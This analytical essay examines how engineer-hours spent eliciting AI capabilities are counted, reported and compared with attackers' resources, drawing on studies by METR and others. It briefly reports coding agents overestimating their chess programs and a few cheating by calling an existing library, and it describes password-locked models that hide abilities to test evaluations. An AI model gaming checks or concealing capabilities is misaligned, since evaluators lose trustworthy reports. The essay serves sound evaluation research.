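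The gains can be large. *Meta-Harness* (2026) used Claude Code to rewrite scaffolds for TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the result beat a hand-engineered scaffold. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it ranked first among all agents using that model, with a score of 37.6% according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). That paper also describes another method that improved from 69.7% to 77.0% on the same benchmark in ten rounds. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports that its own method reached 73.7% on its development tasks after 31 task runs, while Meta-Harness levelled off at 63.2% after 98, but this comparison was not independent.

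None of these results includes a figure for human time. The papers count rounds, task runs or tokens, and *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that limits scaffold-improving agents by number of trials. The gain from 69.7% to 77.0% took ten rounds, but we can't tell how many points were gained per engineer-hour. People still had to design the optimiser, choose the tasks and check the results, which could have taken a week or half a year.

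An agent that tries more changes has more chances to get a high score by luck. Suppose that chance typically moves a score by about 5 points between runs, and that all seven of the overnight changes are useless. The best of the seven reruns will still average about 7 points above the agent's true score. With 50 useless changes, the best will average about 11 points above it. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites a study that found limited gains on tasks the optimiser had not seen, and that warned of exaggerated improvements when the same tasks are used for both development and testing.

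*Meta-Harness* argues that overfitted code is easy to spot, because a person can see a long chain of special cases. Checking the code for them still takes human hours.

Leaving the checking to the coding agent would be risky. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had Claude Code and Codex write 34 chess programs in 17 programming languages. The agents tested their own programs as they worked, and overestimated the programs' playing strength by 200 to 1,100 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. An error of 200 points is enough to pick the wrong favourite in a match. The agents had played too few games, at too fast a pace. Because they used these estimates to decide when to stop, they tended to stop too early. A few also cheated by calling an existing chess library.

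Acher and Jézéquel recorded how many prompts and tokens each program took and how much it cost. A typical program in a mainstream language took a handful of prompts and cost about $2 to $30, while one in a harder language took about 25 to 50 prompts and cost about $60 to $480. Prompts are easy to count, but one may take ten seconds to write and another an hour.

### Activity and results per hour

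The available studies don't support any single factor for adjusting engineer-hours reported in 2026 for comparison with older figures. Doubling the 2026 hours, for example, would assume that AI tools make every engineer twice as productive.

METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. In February 2026, METR published early results from a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, so either result could be due to chance.

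METR also considers the estimates unreliable because some developers avoided working without AI. More developers than before refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which would have shown a tenfold gain. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

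Some participants also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran.

Larger studies have counted output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double merged pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) per engineer. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that rise would have happened without AI, and the main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

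The company's spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Each developer undid more changes than before, but the share of changes undone didn't rise, so quality didn't obviously collapse. Still, He and colleagues stress that they can't tell how much the additional code accomplished. Elicitation carries a similar risk, because a team's hours may fall either because agents do the work well or because nobody reads what the agents changed.

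The gap between activity and results is widest in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Developers who had adopted every type of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. The number of new apps grew in most of the app marketplaces examined, but total use of new apps did not.

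Demirer and colleagues blame the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code. In economists' terms, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows what this implies:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is the final output, A is the work that agents produce and H is human effort. All three start at 1, and the exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If agents produce twice as much while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If agents produce an unlimited amount, it rises by only 26%. Nobody has estimated this elasticity for elicitation, and it may be different there, particularly if a program can score each change automatically.

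Surveys give higher figures. In METR (2026), a survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. People use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which inflates the gain in speed. For example, having an agent try 50 wordings of one instruction saves an engineer days of manual work, but she would never have done that work herself. METR doubts even the estimates of value. Its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, reported smaller gains than any other group.

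In a February 2026 analysis, METR (2026) also tried to estimate time savings from records of the work itself. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long, depending on the person. METR regards this as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, partly because staff chose which tasks to give to Claude Code.

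The table converts each result into the number of hours with AI that would match 100 hours without it. The conversion for He and Demirer assumes that developers' monthly hours stayed the same.

| Study | Measure | Change with AI | Hours that match 100 without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, new recruits | Time per task | 4% less | 96 |
| METR, returning developers | Time per task | 18% less | 82 |
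| Demirer and colleagues | Releases | 1.3 times | 77 |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests | 1.46 times | 68 |
| METR, survey | Value of work, self-reported | 1.4 to 2 times | 50 to 71 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Commits | 2.8 times | 36 |
| METR, survey | Speed, self-reported | 3 times | 33 |
| METR, transcripts | Time saved on selected tasks | 1.5 to 13 times | 8 to 67 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Lines of code | 17.3 times | 6 |

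A range of 6 to 96 hours is too wide to use as a conversion factor. I give more weight to the upper rows, because a higher score on separate test tasks is more like a release than a line of code. But none of these studies measured elicitation, and the effect surely varies between engineers, as skill and familiarity do.

### The same eight hours with better tools

The amount people can do with AI in a fixed number of hours can also change quickly. In a study by RAND, an American research institute, novices and more technical users had eight hours to attempt hacking challenges with chatbots based on leading models from August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage.

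Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the human operators did little except deal with hung processes.

This doesn't quite show that novices can now do in one hour what they couldn't do in eight, because the researchers operated Claude Code themselves, and both the models and the way of using them had changed. In one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had made on the target. Still, a 2025 report that people had failed after eight hours would have been accurate when it came out but a poor guide to the risk by April 2026.

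If evaluators allow 80 engineer-hours of elicitation for every model they test, later models receive more elicitation because the engineers have better coding agents. Some of the apparent progress between models would then come from the engineers' tools.

### Comparing people and agents by cost

METR has proposed measuring human and agent effort on one scale, using money instead of time. An agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets, and the human overtakes it on larger ones.

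METR estimated how many hours of human work went into speeding up training in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two prolific contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six improvements that saved 9.8% of the training time, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR combined their answers with a language model's estimates for the other improvements and settled on 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

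The estimates of human time in this comparison are unreliable, for reasons that also affect elicitation logs. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. One contributor estimated that an improvement took 40 hours, but the language model, working mainly from the finished code, estimated about seven. METR also left out around 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over his 18 improvements, that is 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours per improvement that the two contributors estimated for the work itself.

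METR then let six models work on the problem alone, spending up to $10,000 on a single run. The expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. It was zero for two older models, because their apparent progress disappeared when METR measured it again. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly by adjusting the same few settings, and gained about 1%. By METR's measure, a person could have made the same gain in 16 hours.

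The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 for each 1%, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000.

Evaluators could use the method for elicitation by recording how much an engineer and a coding agent each raise the score on development tasks for a given budget. METR mentions elicitation as a kind of AI research in which progress may take few resources to verify. But the method works best when progress is smooth, and fixing one bug can raise an agent's score by 12 points overnight. The method also compares people working alone with agents working alone, so it leaves out engineers who direct several agents.

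### Two, six or 24 hours

Suppose such an engineer starts four coding agents at 10 a.m. and all four work on the scaffold for Model A until 4 p.m. She spends 30 minutes writing instructions, makes 18 checks of three minutes each, and takes 36 minutes to read the results. She therefore gives the agents two hours of attention, and she spends the rest of the day on another project. Few people work this way all day. Of the seven METR staff, the heaviest user averaged 2.3 main agents at once, and the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5.

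| Entry | What it counts | How a reader could misunderstand it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | The engineer's attention | As two hours of work by hand |
| 6 hours | Time from start to finish | As most of a day's work on Model A |
| 24 hours | Running time of the four agents together | As three days of an engineer's work |

Only the two hours are engineer-hours in the sense used so far. Recording six hours would count her time on the other project towards Model A, and if she also logged that time under the other project, her recorded day would be four hours too long. Six would be correct if watching the agents had kept her from doing anything else. The 24 hours include no human work beyond the two hours, so reporting them as engineer-hours would overstate her effort twelvefold.

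The two hours are also hard to measure, because she has to add up 18 short interruptions. METR's transcript analysis used a rule that a program can apply. It divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts each window in which the person typed at least one message, only once even if she wrote to several agents. Suppose she sends instructions in each of the first three windows and types a message at each check, always in a new window. The rule counts 21 windows, or 3.5 hours, because it treats each three-minute check as ten minutes, though it leaves out the 36 minutes of reading. The rule is acceptable for comparing days or people, but a handwritten log would be more accurate here.

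Logging only human attention takes no extra work and keeps the definition used for older figures, but it counts two hours spent directing four agents the same as two hours spent editing a prompt. A reader would think the team directing agents had made little effort, when it may have tested more ideas than a 2024 team could in a week.

Estimating how long the agents' work would have taken a person, as METR did, would be a poor way to measure elicitation effort. METR used a language model whose estimates differed from human ones by a factor of two to three on average, and instructed it to count failed and abandoned work as zero. Excluding that work made sense for measuring useful output, but failed attempts are much of the evidence supporting a low score.

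There is a stronger case for giving up hours altogether, because the automated optimisers already report task runs and tokens, which computers record exactly. But these figures don't show whether a skilled engineer supervised the search or whether anyone read the agents' changes. Adding everything up in dollars also hides how much of the work people did. At $150 an hour, two hours of attention and $180 of computing cost $480, the same as 3.2 hours of work without any agents.

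The best option is to report human attention with the agents' work beside it and never add the two together. Running time is the weakest part of that second figure, because an agent may spend hours waiting for tests or repeating itself, and a faster model could do the same work in half the time. The number of changes tried, the number of task runs and the cost are more informative, and the logs contain most of them already. The entry for Model A could read:

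> We spent 2 engineer-hours directing and checking four coding agents, which ran for 24 agent-hours in total and cost $180. The agents tried 31 changes, each on all 40 development tasks. We kept three of the changes after one engineer had read the code.

If the engineer had spent ten minutes starting an automatic search and left it running for a week, the engineer-hours would be close to zero, and nearly all the information about the effort would be in the cost and number of trials. The ten minutes would still be worth reporting, because readers could see from them that nobody checked the result.

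## What a reader can conclude from a reported figure

Two hypothetical testing companies, Alder and Birch, evaluate the same new model on the same 100 hacking tasks. Each reports that its agent solved 30 of them after "120 hours of elicitation". A reader deciding whether the model is safe to release wants to know how likely it is that someone else could get it to solve 50 or 60. The reader has to ask six questions to find out that the two reports support quite different answers.

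### Six questions about 120 hours

| Question | Alder | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose hours? | Two engineers who wrote the scaffold, and a hacking specialist | Eight contractors who had never seen the scaffold |
| On which model? | The release version, with refusals removed | An early version for 80 hours, then the release version for 40, with safeguards on |
| On which activities? | All on improving the agent, including 45 hours on ideas that failed | 50 on environments, 25 on supervising runs, 45 on improving the agent |
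| Recorded how? | Daily log | From memory, a month later |
| With what access? | Three weeks, with fine-tuning and the model's full reasoning | Five days, with no fine-tuning and only the model's answers |
| What did the last 40 hours add? | From 31 to 32 development tasks | From 22 to 31 development tasks |

Alder's three people worked an average of 40 hours each, and Birch's eight contractors worked an average of 15. The contractors probably spent much of that time learning how the scaffold worked. Alder also had someone who could tell why an attack had failed, which an engineer without hacking experience might not see.

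Birch's 80 hours on the early version are useful only to the extent that the two versions behave alike. The safeguards matter more, because an agent that refuses a task fails it however capable the model is. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to name the exact version they tested and the safeguards active at the time. They warn that a company can make a model look less dangerous than it is by publishing only results obtained with safeguards on, since users may later get around those safeguards. Their summary checklist covers the elicitation techniques used but not the hours of labour.

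Only 45 of Birch's hours went into improving the agent. If the contractors split those 45 hours between the two versions in the same proportion as their total hours, they spent about 15 on the agent for the release version. Birch's 120 hours would therefore be about 15 if counted the way Alder counts them.

The method of recording makes little difference in this case. Birch's 15 hours might have been 10 or 25, but no plausible error of memory would bring the figure close to Alder's 120. The method would matter more if Birch had reported 90 hours of work on the agent.

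A team's access to the model determines which attackers its result is relevant to. Of these two results, only Alder's is evidence about attackers who have the model's weights and can fine-tune it, because Alder fine-tuned the model and still got it to complete only 30 tasks. Birch couldn't see the model's reasoning, so its contractors had to guess why many runs had failed.

Alder's last 40 hours added one task, which could be chance. Its engineers knew the scaffold well, so slowness alone is unlikely to explain their lack of progress. Birch's agent, by contrast, was still improving quickly when the five days ended.

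A reader can reasonably conclude from Alder's report that a similar team using similar methods wouldn't get much beyond 30 tasks. Birch's 30 is only a lower bound. A reader might put the chance that the testers missed a real ability at 0.2 for Alder and 0.7 for Birch. By the calculation in the first section, Alder's low score then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by 5, and Birch's by 1.4. Both probabilities are guesses, but setting them equal would be hard to justify.

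Few published figures come with this much detail. A reader can conclude from METR's figure of two to three engineer-weeks that the work took weeks rather than an afternoon, but little more.

### An attacker's labour

For a dangerous ability, the reader also has to consider what an attacker could achieve with more time than the evaluator had. METR allows for this in its example protocol for testing autonomous abilities. A developer runs the model on the tasks and combines the results into one score. The developer then adjusts the score for what the model might do after further training or "n months of elicitation effort", and compares it with a threshold at which the developer has promised to take precautions.

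The protocol groups tasks into levels by how long they take people, with each level about four times as long as the one below. Adding up the average success rates at all levels gives a total L, which converts into a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L ÷ 60

This calculation is simpler than fitting a curve, as Kwa and colleagues later did. Suppose a model's success rates are 1.0 on tasks of one to four minutes, 0.9 on the next level, 0.6 on the next and 0.2 on tasks of one to four hours, and that it fails everything longer. L is 2.7 and the horizon is 0.7 hours. If a few months of elicitation raised the last two rates by 0.25 each, L would rise to 3.2 and the horizon would double to 1.4 hours. A developer with a threshold of one hour would have to act if it used the adjusted horizon, but not if it used the measured one.

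The 0.25 is invented, and METR gave no formula for it. METR had rough estimates of the size of elicitation gaps and suggested that a similar method could show how the score rises with effort. In the meantime, it set a very conservative bound of one hour. It thought that keeping, using or deploying a model with a measured horizon below that was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. The horizons of leading models have since far exceeded an hour, so their developers can't use that bound to avoid estimating the adjustment.

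In the developer framework quoted in the first section, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft calls for extrapolating elicitation resources to those of attackers. The quoted sentence follows a list of elicitation methods that includes fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and several agents working together. Microsoft doesn't say in that passage how many people or hours it has in mind, or how to extrapolate.

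Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps the sentence almost unchanged but changes the timetable. Microsoft had promised to repeat the full assessment, including elicitation, at least every six months. It now promises to do so when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for example because users can now fine-tune it. Microsoft keeps the six-month schedule for a screening on general benchmarks, which it uses to track progress in fine-tuning and tools. If the screening result is reassuring, an old elicitation figure could stand for a long time while attackers' tools improve.

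Other developers are no more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI 90% on whether elicitation matches what attackers could do, Anthropic 75%, the same as Microsoft, and five of the twelve developers 0%. The reviewers note that Anthropic and Microsoft give no quantitative details. These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do in practice.

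Extrapolating from a reported figure requires a description of the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects the descriptions in AI developers' policies. Many of the policies use labels such as "well-resourced" without defining them, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker. The AI company Magic is unusually specific, describing someone with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing.

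Zhang also describes an attacker tier from a RAND report on the theft of model weights, in which one skilled person has a few weeks and up to $10,000. The table compares these two attackers and an invented group with an evaluator who spent 100 hours on elicitation. A week counts as 40 hours, and "a few weeks" counts as three.

| Attacker | People and time | Hours | Ratio to the evaluator's 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
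| RAND's lone professional | 1 person, 3 weeks | 120 | 1.2 |
| Magic's undergraduate-level attacker | 1 person, 13 weeks | 520 | 5.2 |
| Invented group | 5 people, 26 weeks | 5,200 | 52 |

The group has 52 times as much labour as the evaluator, but its agent won't be 52 times as good. If the evaluator's agent solves 30 tasks out of 100, the group's agent can solve at most about 3.3 times as many.

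How much better it would be depends on how quickly the returns diminish. On the curve given earlier, 5,200 hours would add 4 points to Anna's score at 100 hours and 18 points to Ben's. If each doubling of the hours added a constant number of points instead, the 5.7 doublings from 100 to 5,200 hours would add about 6 points at 1 point per doubling, or 29 at 5 points per doubling. An evaluator could estimate the points per doubling from the scores after 25, 50 and 100 hours, but would then be predicting almost six doublings from two.

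A group planning an attack also won't spend all 5,200 hours on elicitation, because it has to choose a target, obtain equipment and avoid the police. If it spends a fifth of its time on the model, the ratio falls to about 10. The evaluator's 100 hours may also build on years of earlier work on a scaffold, though attackers can download good scaffolds for free.

The evaluator wants a high average over 100 tasks, while an attacker may need only one successful break-in and can keep trying. Zhang asks whether five or a hundred attempts per task would better represent the time and money of a given attacker. If an agent has a 2% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 10% with five attempts and 87% with a hundred, though the extra 95 attempts take almost no labour.

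A computing budget can matter more than staff time, and a comparison of hours leaves it out. At the $150 an hour that METR used for human work, the 520 hours of Magic's attacker would be worth $78,000, about a thirteenth of the attacker's computing budget.

A more detailed description of the attacker wouldn't necessarily narrow the range. One of Zhang's categories is a group of 12 to 30 people with defined roles, and another is a period of one to six months. At 167 hours per person per month, an attacker who fits both could have from about 2,000 to 30,000 hours.

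A reader can still use the ratio to spot implausible claims. An evaluator with 100 hours can't plausibly claim to have matched the effort of five people working for half a year, but could claim to have matched that of RAND's lone professional, at least in labour.

### The case for and against hours

Hours are easy to record, and managers and ministers can understand them without knowing what a scaffold is. They are also much easier than tokens or task runs to compare with what is known about the attackers an evaluator is worried about. Police and intelligence services may be able to guess how many people a criminal group has and how long it has been working, but nobody could estimate how many prompts it has tried.

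A reported number of hours is most informative when it is small. If a company spends four hours on a new kind of model and reports a low score, readers know that the score came from a first attempt, however good the engineers were. They learn much less from knowing whether the company spent 1,000 hours or 2,000.

The main objection to counting hours is that they don't measure what the work achieved. Suppose two teams find the same 12 improvements, one in 40 hours and the other in 160. Their agents are equally good, but the slower team appears four times as thorough. A team that buys better tools or hires a more experienced engineer may report fewer hours even as its results improve.

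Padding would become a serious problem if anyone rewarded long hours. If a regulator required at least 200 hours of elicitation for every model, a team whose score had stopped rising after 120 would spend another 80 on unproductive work, such as rereading old transcripts. Another team could stop at 200 and still comply, even if its score was rising quickly. Every report would probably end up giving a figure slightly above 200, and readers would learn almost nothing from it. Requiring evaluators to disclose their hours is safer than setting a minimum.

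### METR's rule for stopping

An alternative to counting hours is to look at the results. METR's elicitation guidelines let evaluators stop improving the agent once no spurious failures remain on the development tasks and they have dealt with every major type of failure. Evaluators can also stop if they have dealt with the five most important causes of failure and new types of failure keep appearing.

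Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 development tasks. In 20 of these failures it receives cut-off instructions, and in 12 it gives up early. It misreads a tool's output in 10, forgets earlier results in 8, makes mistakes in cryptography in 6 and fails for various other reasons in 4. The engineers fix the first two causes, which are spurious. They also reformat the tool's output, give the agent a file for notes and try three approaches to the cryptography, none of which helps. The agent now fails 35 tasks, mostly at stages it had not reached before. If none of the new failures is spurious, the engineers may stop.

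This rule treats fast and slow teams alike and makes padding pointless. But in the example it lets the engineers stop just after a gain of 25 tasks, when more work might well bring another large gain. It also leaves them to decide which failures are "major".

Sorting failures into spurious and real is another weak point. According to the guidelines, a spurious failure caused by the agent's habits keeps recurring in the same direction, and an attentive person without special expertise could notice and correct it. An engineer who doesn't see how to correct such a failure will classify it as real. METR asks only for a good-faith best effort against real failures, and the score doesn't show whether that effort took one hour or three weeks.

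Reported hours help most when a reviewer is judging the failures that remain in the final test. METR suggests that an outside reviewer read the transcripts of that test and check that every remaining failhas an explanation and a permitted reason. One permitted reason is that the evaluators tried to fix that kind of failure during development and didn't succeed. The reviewer can't see the attempt in the final transcripts, but could find it in a log entry such as "cryptography errors, 14 hours, three approaches, no gain".

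METR points out that some technique might improve the model's reasoning on every task without any pattern in the failures suggesting it, so engineers who work from failures could follow the rule perfectly and still miss a large gain.

METR uses both time and results to judge how much elicitation is enough. If a team at an AI developer works for a month without eliciting much greater capabilities, METR considers that "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. If the score kept rising during that month, that would be evidence against this conclusion, while an afternoon without progress would be only very weak evidence for it. Three engineers working full-time for a month would put in about 500 hours, four times Alder's total.

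METR gives two reasons for saying only "moderately". The team may have been unlucky and missed a simple trick, and general progress with agents may later make large gains easy. Extra hours reduce the first risk but not the second.

### Declarations

METR wants evaluators to declare two things at the end of an evaluation. The first, described earlier, is that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and so don't expect another team to improve much on their score. The second is that their safety margin is large enough that their projection of what the model could do with more elicitation, training or time won't be far too low.

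An evaluator who knows little can honestly make the first declaration. Birch's contractors may well know of no easy improvement after 15 hours with an unfamiliar scaffold. Alder's engineers could make the same declaration after trying dozens of changes, and it would be much stronger evidence that no easy improvement exists. The hours and the list of failed ideas help a reader tell these cases apart.

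The second declaration is harder to make confidently because evaluators must estimate the value of someone else's months of work, which is the same problem as with the 5,200 hours.

### A second team

Ideally, METR would test these declarations afterwards. Another team would try to improve the score significantly, and the evaluators would later compare their projection with what the model turned out to do.

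Suppose Alder gives a second team its agent, the development tasks and 60 hours, then scores the resulting agent on the separate test tasks. A score of 33 out of 100 could easily be due to chance and would not contradict Alder's first declaration, but a score of 55 would show that Alder had missed a large improvement.

Interpreting the second team's result requires knowing how many hours it spent. A failure after five hours barely tests the declaration. If the team reaches 55 only after 2,000 hours, that wouldn't necessarily show that Alder was wrong, because METR's basic criterion is whether another team could improve the score "rapidly and predictably". Applying that criterion requires measuring time, so hours are still needed when elicitation is judged by its results.

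A second team that starts from Alder's agent may miss the same useful changes that Alder missed. Starting from scratch takes longer but allows a rough estimate of how many changes both teams missed. If Alder finds *a* useful changes, the second team finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, the estimated total, including those neither team found, is *ab* ÷ *c*. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

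With 12 changes from Alder, 8 from the second team and 6 in common, the estimated total is 16. The teams have found 14 of these, so about 2 remain. If they have only 2 in common, the estimated total is 48 and about 30 remain. Both estimates assume that all changes are equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Engineers read the same papers and try the same obvious ideas first, so the overlap will usually be too large and the estimate of what remains too small. The calculation doesn't measure how many points the missing changes are worth. Outside teams with different habits, like those Palisade attracted with its contests, would make independence a more reasonable assumption.

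Cost is the main obstacle to having a second team repeat an evaluation. METR considered a month and less than $2 million reasonable for one evaluation, so a developer that runs ten a year could spend up to $20 million. Repeating each one in full would double that, though a second team could save money by reusing the environments and tasks. Developers have also made few commitments to replication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores them on having third parties replicate their evaluations. Its highest scores are 50% for Anthropic and 25% for OpenAI, and it notes that both companies decide for themselves whether to do it.

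METR's guidelines also suggest, but don't require, a check that doesn't need a second team. A developer trains a copy of a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The evaluators apply their whole procedure to the copy without knowing the password, and the developer then compares their score with the copy's score when the password is used. If the evaluators reach 12 and the copy reaches 30 with the password, their procedure has missed 18 points.

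A test with a known answer could also show how effective a team's hours are. If Alder brings out the hidden ability in 25 hours and Birch fails to in 120, a reader has good reason to give an hour of Alder's work more weight in other evaluations too. The comparison is imperfect, because a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to bring out than one that a model has never shown.
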